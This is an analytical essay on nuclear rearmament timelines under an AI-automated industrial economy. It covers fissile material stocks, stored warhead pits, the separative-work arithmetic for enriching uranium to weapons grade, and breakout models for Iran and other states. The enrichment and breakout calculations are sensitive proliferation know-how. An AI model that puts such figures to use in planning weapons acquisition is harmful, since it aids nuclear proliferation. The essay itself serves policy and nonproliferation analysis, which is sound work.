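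Robots in 2026 fall well short of what the argument needs. Factories worldwide use millions of robot arms, which are stronger and more precise than people but mostly repeat motions that engineers programmed. Setting up an arm often costs several times as much as the arm. Amazon uses more than a million mobile robots to move goods around its warehouses, and a few factories run with nobody inside, but workers still assemble the vast majority of wiring bundles by hand.

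Progress on dexterity has been quick, though. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation challenges that seemed beyond any current system. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers, and Holson wrote a harder set, which was still undone when Binder surveyed the field in mid-2026. Production of humanoid robots is small. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped just over 5,000 in 2025, and the American companies Figure and 1X have factories that could each make about 10,000 a year. (Tesla has talked of a million a year, but Binder was still waiting for the 10,000 it had promised for 2025.)

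Another common objection is that adoption would be slow. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, points out that electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power. Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Robots that can do a worker's job should also spread more like newly arrived workers than like a new kind of engine, because employers would not have to reorganise everything around them. The speed of adoption affects when automated industry arrives, but not how quickly a state could rearm afterwards.

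Binder expects regulation to slow growth without stopping it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and stronger than those that banned them. A government that wanted nuclear weapons could waive its own building rules, but it would still face opposition from other governments, which treat an enrichment plant very differently from a car factory. Competition between countries is therefore a weaker argument for enrichment plants than for ordinary industry.

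The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* presents evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, and argues that this undercuts forecasts in which research speeds up further research. This objection does not affect Binder's result, because the calculation includes no research. The more extreme speeds that Davidson and Hadshar describe are more vulnerable to it, because they depend on robots becoming cheaper as production grows.

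None of these replies gives a probability. A commentator who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, but a conditional question about rearmament requires only that such an explosion be possible.

### A nuclear arsenal that doubled every 20 months

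Nuclear weapons production has already grown about as fast as Binder's automated economy, and it did so with human workers. The US government's declassified count of its stockpile gives these totals:

| Year | Warheads | Net increase over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 |
| 1951 | 438 | 139 |
| 1952 | 841 | 403 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 328 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 534 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 719 |
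| 1956 | 3,692 | 1,270 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 1,851 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 1,802 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 4,953 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 6,340 |

The stockpile grew 62-fold in ten years, doubling about every 1.7 years. The supply of fissile material and pits did not prevent this growth, and a single plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, made most of the pits. So nuclear weapons can be mass-produced, at least by a rich country that wants thousands of them.

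The growth in warheads overstates the growth in material, because newer designs needed less material per warhead. The United States also began the decade with working reactors, an enrichment plant, tested designs and experienced staff. A disarmed state might have none of these. The early years of the US program are a closer match, and growth was much slower then. In 1947, two years after the first test, the stockpile held 13 weapons.

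The surge at the end of the 1950s also depended on reactors and enrichment plants that the government had ordered near the beginning of the decade. Output grew rapidly even though it took years to get the full benefit from a plant after ordering it.

### Growth and the time to build one plant

A larger economy can build more plants at once, which raises the yearly output of weapons (*r* in the earlier formula) but does not necessarily shorten the delay before the first weapon (*D*).

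Shulman's interview is a good example of how easily the number of plants that can be built gets confused with the time each one takes. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the growth Shulman described would eventually mean building thousands of nuclear power stations every couple of months, when the world struggles to build a dozen a year. Shulman answered that the robot workforce would have grown in proportion, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates would welcome the construction if others refused. This is a good answer about the number of stations, but it doesn't address construction time, and would hold even if each station took ten years to build.

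Binder gave a similar answer about computer chips when a reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another title for the first part of the series, suggested studying whether chip production would hold growth back. Binder doubted that it would, partly because an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry concerned. A state waiting for its first weapon can't make up for the lead time this way.

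In Binder's results, growth depends little on quick construction. With no delay for equipment, the economy doubles in about 1.0 years if the average delay for structures is six months, and in 1.4 years if it is two years. Since builders install materials gradually, Binder takes the average delay to be about half the construction time, so a two-year delay corresponds to a building that takes four years. An economy could therefore double every 17 months even if every factory and power station took four years to build.

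The growth models also leave out nuclear weapons plants. Binder counts privately owned equipment and buildings, then adds roads, water systems and public electricity, but not the government-owned complex that makes American nuclear weapons. He includes private nuclear power stations only within the average for their industry. Binder argues that an automated economy would outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, citing artillery shells and drones, but for nuclear weapons he is extrapolating from the rest of industry.

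Extra resources shorten a single project somewhat. In the rough split of the schedule by Harney and colleagues, extra resources could not shorten 182 of the 338 weeks. On that assumption, ten times the resources would reduce the total to about 198 weeks, saving 140. But waiting for the economy to grow tenfold would take about 208 weeks at a doubling time of 1.2 years, or about 130 weeks at a doubling time of nine months, Binder's figure for factories that never stop. The wait would use up most or all of the saving, so a state in a hurry would do better to start immediately and add resources as they become available.

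The best evidence for a shorter delay is therefore Binder's estimate of construction speed, not the growth rate. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took 168 days. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night, with AI planning the deliveries, could plausibly finish factories in three to six months. If enrichment plants and reactors could be built that quickly, most of the argument that material production is the slow step would fail.

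That estimate is a judgement based mainly on one exceptional car factory. Binder thinks robots could build the shell of an industrial building fairly easily, but that the inside would be harder, especially in process plants and chip factories, which are packed with equipment. Some specialised equipment now takes more than a year to arrive. Automated suppliers could shorten that wait, but a supplier that has never made a component would first have to learn how.

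A centrifuge enrichment plant consists largely of many copies of the same machine, which automated industry should be good at making. A reactor, by contrast, is a single large project, and reprocessing and pit plants need heavy protection against radiation or contamination, and checks before they receive fissile material. Robots don't need the same protection as people, so a government willing to accept more risk might simplify some of these measures.

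A rearming state might also build plants to last only a few years, if it cared more about its first hundred weapons than about operating costs in thirty years. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers cheap, short-lived capital as a way to grow faster, and finds that construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. The time saved would depend on the kind of plant. Enrichment has the best chance of matching Binder's three to six months, because a state can start using part of an enrichment plant while it is still adding machines, but a reactor can't produce plutonium until it is complete.

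## How much fissile material and how many finished pits already exist

How fast robots could build an enrichment plant or a reactor matters only to a state that needs new fissile material. The United States stopped making weapons plutonium in 1988 and HEU in 1992, and Britain and France had stopped making both by 1996, yet all three still have arsenals and are modernising them. A disarmed state might also have plenty of material left, depending on what it, or whoever disarmed it, did with the stock.

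### World stocks

In *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. These totals leave out material still in used reactor fuel. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU but only 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Most of the other 430 tonnes of plutonium came from civil reprocessing plants.

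*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, includes the panel's estimates for each country. The table gives them in tonnes, with the number of significant quantities in brackets. The conversion assumes that the HEU is 90% U-235, so one significant quantity is about 28 kg of HEU. "Other plutonium" is material that states separated outside their weapons programmes or have promised not to use in weapons.

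| Country | HEU for weapons | Plutonium for weapons | Other plutonium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 672 (24,000) | 88 (11,000) | 106 (13,000) |
| United States | 361 (13,000) | 38.4 (4,800) | 49.4 (6,200) |
| France | 25 (900) | 6 (750) | 99 (12,000) |
| United Kingdom | 22 (790) | 3.2 (400) | 117 (15,000) |
| China | 14 (500) | 2.9 (360) | 0.04 (5) |
| Pakistan | 5.5 (200) | 0.62 (78) | None |
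| India | None | 0.73 (91) | 11 (1,400) |
| Israel | 0.3 (11) | 0.87 (110) | None |
| North Korea | 0.3 to 1.9 (12 to 67) | 0.04 (5) | None |
| Japan | None | None | 44.4 (5,600) |
| World | 1,100 (40,000) | 140 (17,500) | 430 (54,000) |

The numbers in brackets are rough. The uncertainty in Russia's HEU alone is 120 tonnes, or more than 4,000 significant quantities. Adding the columns together would be misleading, because a modern warhead usually contains both materials.

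The significant quantity overstates how much material an experienced nuclear power needs for a warhead. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (2026) estimates that 300 French warheads contain 1.2 tonnes of plutonium and 5 tonnes of HEU, or 4 kg of plutonium and 17 kg of HEU each. At that rate, France's military stock would be enough for about 1,500 warheads, five times as many as it has now.

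France is about to use some of this reserve. In March 2026 President Macron announced an increase in the arsenal, and the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said that uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War would be enough for all the new ones. The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* adds that a large expansion would be limited by the 1996 halt in production. One analysis that Kristensen and Korda cite suggests that France may have made only 6 to 10 tonnes of weapon-grade HEU, enough for 360 to 600 current warheads.

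A country that gave up its military stock could still have fissile material. Britain has about 36 times as much civil plutonium as military plutonium. A country could also well give up its warheads but keep its nuclear submarines, and the United States has set aside 85 tonnes of HEU for naval reactors, roughly 3,000 significant quantities if it is weapon-grade.

Reactor-grade plutonium, the kind found in spent fuel from power stations, can also be used in weapons, although designers prefer a purer mixture. A former nuclear power's tested designs would probably have used the purer kind, so switching to reactor-grade plutonium might require some design work or reduce its confidence in the resulting weapons.

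Countries without nuclear weapons have little HEU. The IAEA counts 158 significant quantities across all of them. Japan has far more plutonium than the others, at 44.4 tonnes, but only 8.6 tonnes of it is in Japan. Britain and France hold the rest.

### Pits from dismantled warheads

A state that kept its old pits could skip core manufacture as well as material production. The United States has the largest known store. It dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023 and keeps most of the pits at the Pantex plant in Texas. Spaulding writes in the Union of Concerned Scientists report *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025) that Pantex is allowed to store up to 20,000 pits and has come close to that limit or passed it. About 4,000 to 5,000 of these are thought to be a strategic reserve. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Plutonium Pit Production Fact Sheet* (2026) lists similar figures of up to 15,000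 "excess" pits and 5,000 in reserve. That is roughly four or five stored pits for every warhead in the current stockpile of about 3,700.

The US government does not publish how many of the existing pits are fit for use. The best precedent for reusing them is the W89, a warhead that American designers built around pits from the retired W68, of which the country had made 5,250. The United States cancelled the W89 at the end of the Cold War, probably after testing the combination underground. *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing* (Spaulding, 2025) treats the test as established fact and counts more than 5,000 pits as proven for reuse.

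The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons complex, is less keen on reusing pits. It has said that up to half of the W93s, a planned type of submarine warhead, may use old pits, but it also contends that reuse is reaching its limit. The NNSA wants two new pit factories and the Union of Concerned Scientists wants to stop them, so both have a reason to interpret the evidence in their own favor. Part of the NNSA's difficulty is fitting old pits into new warheads. A rearming state could put its pits back into the designs they came from, if it had kept the drawings or the other parts.

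Storage conditions are a more serious worry, because moist air corrodes plutonium. Spaulding reports that the board overseeing safety at American nuclear weapons sites found 14% of the pits at Pantex in unsealed containers in 2021, up from 8% in 2014. The contractor blamed a lack of funding and priority. A disarmed state would presumably have even less interest in paying for sealed containers.

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, isn't a fissile material, but modern warheads use it to increase their yield. Half of it decays every 12 years, so a state that stopped making it 36 years ago would have an eighth of its stock left. Vautrin made an exception for tritium when she said France had enough material, and France is arranging to produce more in a civil power reactor at Civaux. A state with thousands of good pits might still have to wait for a reactor to make tritium, or accept weapons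 that do without it.

### How pits age

Radioactive decay slowly damages plutonium, even in a perfect container. The most recent public assessment is *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the unclassified summary of a study that Congress ordered from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The weapons laboratories have seen some effects of ageing since 2010, but JASON concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on current performance.

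JASON did not publish a new lifetime estimate. It expects the laboratories to have updated assessments for each type of weapon by fiscal year 2030, and the NNSA has withheld the full study. The best-known estimate is therefore still from JASON's 2006 study, which found that the first stage, which contains the pit, has a credible minimum lifetime of more than 100 years in most types of warhead. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports this figure alongside the new findings. In 2012, the Livermore laboratory reported no unexpected problems in plutonium that it had artificially aged to the equivalent of about 150 years.

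JASON sounded less sure in 2019, when it urged the country in a two-page letter to restart pit production "expeditiously". Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production*, took the letter to imply that research had not yet shown how long serious degradation takes. The 2026 summary is more reassuring about the present but leaves that timescale open, and JASON still recommends some production capacity as insurance.

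Almost all the pits in today's American warheads date from between 1978 and 1989. If the 2006 figure for pit lifetime holds, the oldest of these should last until at least 2078. A state with similar pits that disarmed in the 2030s could then still use them to rearm forty years later.

A pit's lifetime also depends on its owner's standards. JASON defines that lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of performance margin in a particular weapon. The United States has to certify its arsenal every year and has high standards, but a government that felt it was in danger might accept lower ones.

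### Seals, blending and burial

For a state that keeps its material in storage and has its workshops ready, the IAEA's conversion times imply a wait of only days or weeks.

International inspection hardly changes those times. Inspectors can use a seal to detect that someone has opened a storage vault and warn other countries, but the seal doesn't make the plutonium inside any harder to use. The warning gives those countries time to respond, and their response might delay rearmament a great deal. Storing material in another country, as Japan does, is a stronger obstacle because the owner would have to get it back first.

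International inspectors or monitors cover about 165 of the 430 tonnes of plutonium outside weapons use, and only about 10 of the 1,240 tonnes of HEU. Much of the rest is covered only by promises. Russia had pledged never to use 25 tonnes of plutonium from old weapons for military purposes, but in October 2025 it passed a law that may have cancelled the pledge. If so, more than 3,000 significant quantities became available for military use without new production.

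Blending down HEU makes rearmament harder. An operator mixes the HEU with less enriched uranium until it is suitable for power reactors, and a state then needs an enrichment plant to make it usable in weapons again. This is less of an obstacle for a state that has such a plant and keeps the blended uranium, because most of the separative work needed to make HEU has already been done.

But blending has been slow. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) estimates that the United States had 18.4 tonnes of HEU waiting for blending at the end of 2023 and 16.1 tonnes a year later. At 2.3 tonnes a year, blending the 361 tonnes the country keeps for weapons would take more than 150 years. A government in a hurry could go much faster, so this pace reflects priorities more than technical limits.

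Plutonium has no equally convenient treatment, because most mixtures of its isotopes will work in a weapon. The United States was diluting some of its surplus with other substances and burying it in New Mexico, a plan estimated to cost $19 billion over three decades, according to Latitude Media's *DOE advances talks to fuel advanced nuclear reactors with old plutonium*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) shows the total American plutonium disposed of as waste rising from 4.7 tonnes in 2022 to 5.3 tonnes in 2024. The country still had 49.4 tonnes of surplus, most of it in weapon components.

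President Trump ordered a halt to most of this work in May 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) is now negotiating with five companies that want to turn nearly 20 tonnes of the surplus into reactor fuel or use it in research. Three Democratic members of Congress objected that this could help nuclear weapons spread (Clarke, 2026, *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*).

How quickly a state could return surplus plutonium to weapons depends on the plutonium's form. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* lists 4.4 tonnes of metal and 15.3 tonnes of oxide, together about 2,500 significant quantities. The IAEA estimates that a state with the right workshops could convert either into weapon components within weeks. Once a reactor has used the plutonium as fuel, the state needs a reprocessing plant to recover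 what is left, and the estimate rises to months even if the plant already exists. To recover buried plutonium, the state would have to dig it up and separate it from whatever it was mixed with.

Russia and the United States began these efforts in the 1990s, and both have now stalled. Given that record, a state that disarmed by choice would probably still have most of its material a generation later. A state defeated in war might lose its material sooner because the victors could take it. Keeping nearly all the pits at one site, as the United States does, would make them easier to seize.

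### Four starting points

A rearming state's position can be reduced to four cases.

| Starting point | Nearest present example | Work remaining on cores and material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored pits | United States | Inspect the pits and restore them if necessary |
| Stored material | France | Make pits or uranium cores |
| Civil nuclear plants only | Germany | Produce weapons material in existing plants, then make cores |
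| Nothing | A country with no nuclear industry | Build the plants, produce the material, then make cores |

Germany and Japan are imperfect examples. Germany has an enrichment plant and no separated plutonium on its territory, but it has some HEU in research reactors and their spent fuel. Japan has no weapons programme, but it counts as a country with stored material because it keeps 8.6 tonnes of plutonium on its territory.

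Let *M* be the time until the state has enough material for its first weapon, *W* the time for all the work it can do meanwhile, and *C* the time to finish the weapon after that. The first weapon then takes

max(*M*, *W*) + *C*.

With stored pits or stored material, *M* is close to zero, so the total is *W* + *C*. Even if robots could build an enrichment plant overnight, the first weapon would not arrive sooner. The delay would come from the remaining steps, which took four years in Harney and colleagues' schedule for a poor state that had been given its HEU.

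For a state that has only civil plants, or nothing at all, *M* is greater than zero, and material production is the slow step if *M* is larger than *W*. For Iran in 2022, the weapon work would have taken much longer than producing the material. A state starting from nothing is the most likely to be delayed by material production, because its *M* includes the time to build the plants.

A state can build warheads from stored plutonium only until the stock runs out. At 4 kg per warhead, Britain's 3.2 tonnes of military plutonium would make 800, far above its declared ceiling of 260. China's 2.9 tonnes would make about 725, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has 620 warheads, so a much larger Chinese arsenal would probably need new plutonium. A state that had kept only 100 kg could make 25 warheads before it had to produce more plutonium in a reactor.

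## How fast uranium enrichment could be expanded

A state with no stored material left can make HEU by building and running an enrichment plant. The running time is the separative work required divided by the plant's yearly capacity. The building time depends on factories, regulators, money and politics. Some recent plants have taken about two years to build, and some planned ones never opened.

### Separative work for one weapon

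An enrichment plant takes in uranium, called the feed, and sorts it into a product with more U-235 and a waste stream, called the tails, with less. An online tutorial, *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* (2020), gives the standard formula for the work this takes:

*W* = *P* × *V*(*p*) + *T* × *V*(*t*) − *F* × *V*(*f*), where *V*(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) ln((1 − *x*)/*x*).

*W* is the separative work in SWU. *P*, *T* and *F* are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and *p*, *t* and *f* are the fractions of U-235 in each. The value function *V* is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. So *W* measures how much the plant separates the isotopes.

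The masses follow from the concentrations, because the plant neither creates nor destroys either isotope. Holdren takes natural uranium with 0.7% U-235, tails with 0.3% and a product with 93%. Each kilogram of product then needs 232 kg of feed and leaves 231 kg of tails, which gives

*W* = 2.2 + 1,331.7 − 1,132.2 ≈ 202 SWU.

For 25 kg of product, that comes to about 5,000 SWU and nearly six tonnes of natural uranium. (Strictly, a significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 rather than 25 kg of uranium, which would raise the work to about 5,400 SWU, but 5,000 is the usual round number.)

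The separative work needed per kilogram of enriched uranium depends only on the U-235 concentrations in the feed, product and tails, not on how good the centrifuges are. A plant can reduce this work by leaving more U-235 in the tails. In an example from the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 8.9 SWU with tails of 0.20% and 7.9 SWU with tails of 0.25%, but the higher tails level requires an extra kilogram of natural uranium. This 11% saving in work would help a state with plenty of uranium, but only slightly.

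Electricity would not be a problem either, even though it grows the slowest of the important industries in Binder's model. Estimates of electricity use at modern centrifuge plants range from about 50 kWh per SWU (World Nuclear Association) to 150 kWh (Holdren). Enriching enough uranium for one weapon would therefore take 250,000 to 750,000 kWh, which costs at most $75,000 at American industrial prices.

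Most of the enrichment work comes early, when there is the most U-238 to remove, as Holdren's figures show. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium requires 232 kg of natural uranium, but under 20 kg of material remains once it has been enriched to 5% U-235, so the plant has far less left to process.

| Starting material | SWU still needed per kg at 93% | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed for 25 kg |
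| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium | 202 | None | About 5,000 |
| Reactor fuel, 5% U-235 | 58 | 71% | About 1,450 |
| HEU, 60% U-235 | 5.3 | 97% | About 130 |

A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel enriched to 5% each year, enough feed for some 40 weapons. A country with a year's fresh fuel in reserve and a plant to enrich it further would therefore start with most of the enrichment work already done.

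### World capacity in weapon equivalents

The yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the world's enrichment plants. The civilian plants operating in 2025 have a combined capacity of about 65 million SWU a year. (The World Nuclear Association, projecting from 2023, expected 62.9 million.) At 5,000 SWU per weapon, that is 13,000 weapon equivalents a year, or about 36 a day.

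That is an upper bound on what these plants could make from natural uranium, and a very loose one. They are set up to produce reactor fuel, and the World Nuclear Association notes that weapons uranium would need plants specially designed for it, so a conversion would cost time and output. Power companies have already contracted for much of the fuel. Thirteen thousand weapons a year would also take about 75,000 tonnes of natural uranium. And nobody controls all the plants: Russia has about 45% of the capacity, and the company Urenco, which has more than a quarter, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and two German power companies. (A stock of reactor fuel could push output above the bound for a while, because each weapon would then need only 1,450 SWU, but the stock would run out.)

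Urenco's plant at Gronau, Germany, has a capacity of 3.6 million SWU a year, so it can perform the 5,000 SWU needed for one weapon in about half a day. Once Germany had adapted even a small part of the plant, the time spent enriching would hardly matter. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has a capacity of 30,000 to 45,000 SWU a year, enough for six to nine weapons. Commercial plants are so much larger than a weapons programme needs that a state with one has, in effect, already built the capacity.

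### What shortened Iran's breakout time

Iran is the best-documented case of the combined effect of centrifuges and uranium stocks, because inspectors counted both for years. The first two estimates in the table are from Albright and Burkhard, and the last two are from US officials, as reported by the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium in stock | Time to material for one weapon |
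| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the 2015 deal took effect | Over 18,000 | 14 tonnes, low-enriched | 2.2 months |
| When its limits came into force | 5,060 | 300 kg, low-enriched | 12.4 months |
| March 2022 | Not given | Included some at 60% | As little as a week |
| May 2025 | About 18,000 | 409 kg at 60%, plus larger low-enriched stocks | Probably under a week |

In May 2025 Iran was running about as many centrifuges as it had owned before the 2015 nuclear deal, but the estimated time to enrich enough uranium for one weapon had fallen from two months to less than a week. This was partly because the newer machines do more work. Holdren puts Iran's total capacity before the June 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, seven to eleven times the 9,000 SWU at most that Heinonen credited to the roughly 9,000 centrifuges working in 2015. The stock of uranium already enriched to 60% had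 a larger effect, because it cut the work needed per weapon from about 5,000 SWU to about 130, a nearly fortyfold reduction.

Iran's centrifuges in 2025 would have needed 18 to 30 days to produce one weapon's worth of material without a stock of enriched uranium. Starting from the stock Iran had, the separative work would have taken less than a day. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) calculated just before the strikes that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week and for eight in under two weeks. They call this a theoretical minimum, since some centrifuges perform poorly and Iran might have chosen to use only a few.

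Experience also shortens the time a country needs to enrich uranium for a weapon. State Department officials thought that even if Iran returned to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, it could produce enough material for a weapon in less than a year, because it had learned to operate better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* had warned that a one-year breakout time might become impossible to restore. Other governments can ship out uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but they can't remove engineers' knowledge. A former nuclear power would have the same advantage for as long as its engineers or good records survived.

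Estimates of how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for a weapon mostly stop after the strikes of June 2025, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. The Institute for Science and International Security left out its breakout estimate for the first time in over 15 years. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it explained that any figure would have required "unsubstantiated speculation" about which centrifuges and how much uranium had survived. The monitoring site Iran Watch did estimate how long Iran would need to produce the fuel for a small arsenal. Its range ran from under a month, if most of the uranium and some machines were recoverable, to several years, if Iran had lost nearly everything.

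The uncertainty hasn't narrowed since a second round of US and Israeli attacks began in February 2026. The IAEA's latest figure for Iran's 60% enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors' only visits in the previous quarter were to the undamaged Bushehr power station.

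For this period, Holdren calculated that if Iran could recover a quarter of its 60% uranium and just 1% of its centrifuges, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for three weapons in four and a half months. The same machines would need about five years to produce enough for one weapon from natural uranium. So, at least for the first few weapons, whether a few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium survive matters more than whether thousands of centrifuges do.

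### Installing machines quickly

Breakout estimates usually start from the centrifuges a country has already installed. The Strategic Simplicity blog post *Coming Up Short* argues that the speed of installing new ones can matter more, and tests this with a deliberately crude model.

The model's first case resembles the 2015 deal. Iran starts with about 5,000 old centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, and adds some 340 old machines a month. It has enough low-enriched uranium for a weapon after seven months and finishes enriching it after nine. Rearranging the plant would bring the total closer to a year. In the second case, Iran starts from the same position but installs about 1,000 machines a month, as it seemed able to do in 2025, and each does around six times as much work as an old one. The total falls to four or five months. In the third case, Iran starts with no centrifuges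 or enriched uranium but installs machines at the fast rate. It finishes in six or seven months, sooner than in the first case, where 5,000 machines were already running.

A formula for a state that starts from nothing makes the reason clearer. Suppose it adds yearly capacity at a steady rate of *a* SWU per year. After *t* years its capacity is *at*, and the separative work it has done is *at*²/2. The time needed to do an amount of work *W* is then

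*t* = √(2*W*/*a*).

Installing machines four times as fast therefore halves the wait. Enriching for a hundred weapons takes ten times as long as for one, whereas a plant of fixed size would take a hundred times as long. The table applies the formula to four installation rates, counting from when the first machines start.

| Rate of installation | Capacity added per year, in SWU | Material for one weapon | Material for a hundred |
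| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's average, 2021 to 2025 | 14,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| The fast case in *Coming Up Short* | 72,000 | 4.5 months | 3.7 years |
| Current extension at Eunice, New Mexico | 350,000 | 2 months | 20 months |
| Three new Chinese plants | 2.6 million | 3 weeks | 7 months |

(The formula gives 4.5 months where the blog post has six or seven, mainly because the post counts each month's machines only from the following month.)

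The first row uses Iran Watch's counts of the advanced centrifuges at Iran's declared plants, which rose by about 13,300 in a little over four years, or roughly 260 a month. This is a quarter of the rate in the blog post's fast case. Strategic Simplicity concedes that Iran may have been drawing on machines it had built earlier, and the counts make this quite likely. A country that had to manufacture its centrifuges at the average pace would need ten months, not much less than the year the 2015 deal aimed for. The argument therefore holds for a state with stored centrifuges or a productive factory for them, but has little bearing on a state with neither.

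An automated industry would presumably have the factory. At a hundred times the rate in *Coming Up Short*, the formula gives two weeks for the first weapon's material and under five months for the hundredth's. Almost all of the wait would then be the time before the first machines start, which the formula leaves out.

### Oak Ridge and the plants of the 2020s

The United States has built an enrichment industry quickly before. Construction at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began in 1943, and by the summer of 1945, about two and a half years later, the site had produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with methods that nobody had used on an industrial scale. The gaseous diffusion plant there, which used about fifty times as much electricity per separative work unit (SWU) as a modern centrifuge plant, started in 1945 and closed in 1985, according to a table published by the Australian Parliament.

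Today's builders of enrichment plants have a proven method but are often slower than earlier builders. The table compares some earlier plants with the main projects from *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), a list of announced projects kept by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM).

| Plant | Yearly capacity, in millions of SWU | Construction began | First output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
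| Oak Ridge diffusion plant | Eventually 7.7 | 1943 | 1945 |
| Urenco, Eunice, original plant | 3, later 4.3 | 2006 | 2010 |
| Orano, extension in France | 2.5 | October 2024 | Expected 2028 |
| Lanzhou 6, Hanzhong 6 and Emeishan 4, China | 1.5 to 2 each | Late 2024 | Expected from late 2026 |
| Urenco, Eunice, second plant | 2.1 | August 2026 | Expected 2032 |
| Orano, Oak Ridge | 7.4 | Awaiting a licence | Not announced |

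China builds enrichment plants the fastest. Zhang (2026) used satellite images to track three new plants there and found that their main buildings went up in roughly 12 to 18 months. Zhang expects the plants to start about two years after ground-breaking and to reach normal operation in 2027. Urenco's second plant at Eunice has about the same capacity, but it will take six years to start producing and ten to reach full output.

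Urenco's reasons are commercial. In POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, a company spokesman says Urenco matches its capacity to long-term contracts and is spreading the installation over a decade so that centrifuge production has time to expand. Urenco moves faster when it adds machines at an existing site. It confirmed a smaller extension at Eunice in July 2023, started the first new machines in May 2025 and had a quarter of a million SWU of new capacity running by the end of that year. The first four of the extension's eight groups of centrifuges were finished early and within budget. Each group adds nearly 90,000 SWU a year, about the combined capacity of all of Iran's plants before the strikes.

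Other projects have been delayed, scaled back or cancelled. Eunice opened in 2010, two years later than the industry had expected in 2006. The American Centrifuge Plant in Piketon, Ohio, was due to start in 2012 with a capacity of 3.8 million SWU a year. Its owner, now called Centrus, halted most of the work in 2009 for lack of finance. The plant now runs 16 centrifuges with about a thousandth of the planned capacity, and Centrus expects the first new capacity there in 2029. Orano's predecessor cancelled a planned $2 billion plant in Idaho. Japan intended to have 1.5 million SWU a year at Rokkasho by 2022 but had only 112,500 in early 2025. As of March 2026, the plant had produced no enriched uranium since 2019.

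Even China's record includes long pauses. Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*, describes two plants whose construction began around the end of 2014, stopped within about a year and resumed only years later. They took eight or nine years to complete, but sat idle for most of that time. A plant's opening date can therefore reflect its owner's priorities more than how fast it could have been built.

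### Which delays automation could shorten

Lack of money or demand explains many of the longest delays. The market price of enrichment fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in 2016, which gave companies little reason to build. A government that wants weapons doesn't need customers, and the cost isn't prohibitive. Orano's planned plant at Oak Ridge will cost about $5 billion for 7.4 million SWU a year. At the same cost per unit of annual capacity, enough capacity for a hundred weapons a year would cost about $340 million, though a smaller plant built by beginners would surely cost more. A decision to rearm would remove most of these delays, whether or not robots built the plants.

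Faster licensing might not bring new capacity online much sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has promised a decision on Orano's plant by the end of April 2027, about 13 months after the application. AI could prepare and check the documents faster, and a government in an emergency could start building without them. But Urenco already holds a licence that covers its second plant at Eunice, and it still doesn't expect that plant to produce anything until 2032.

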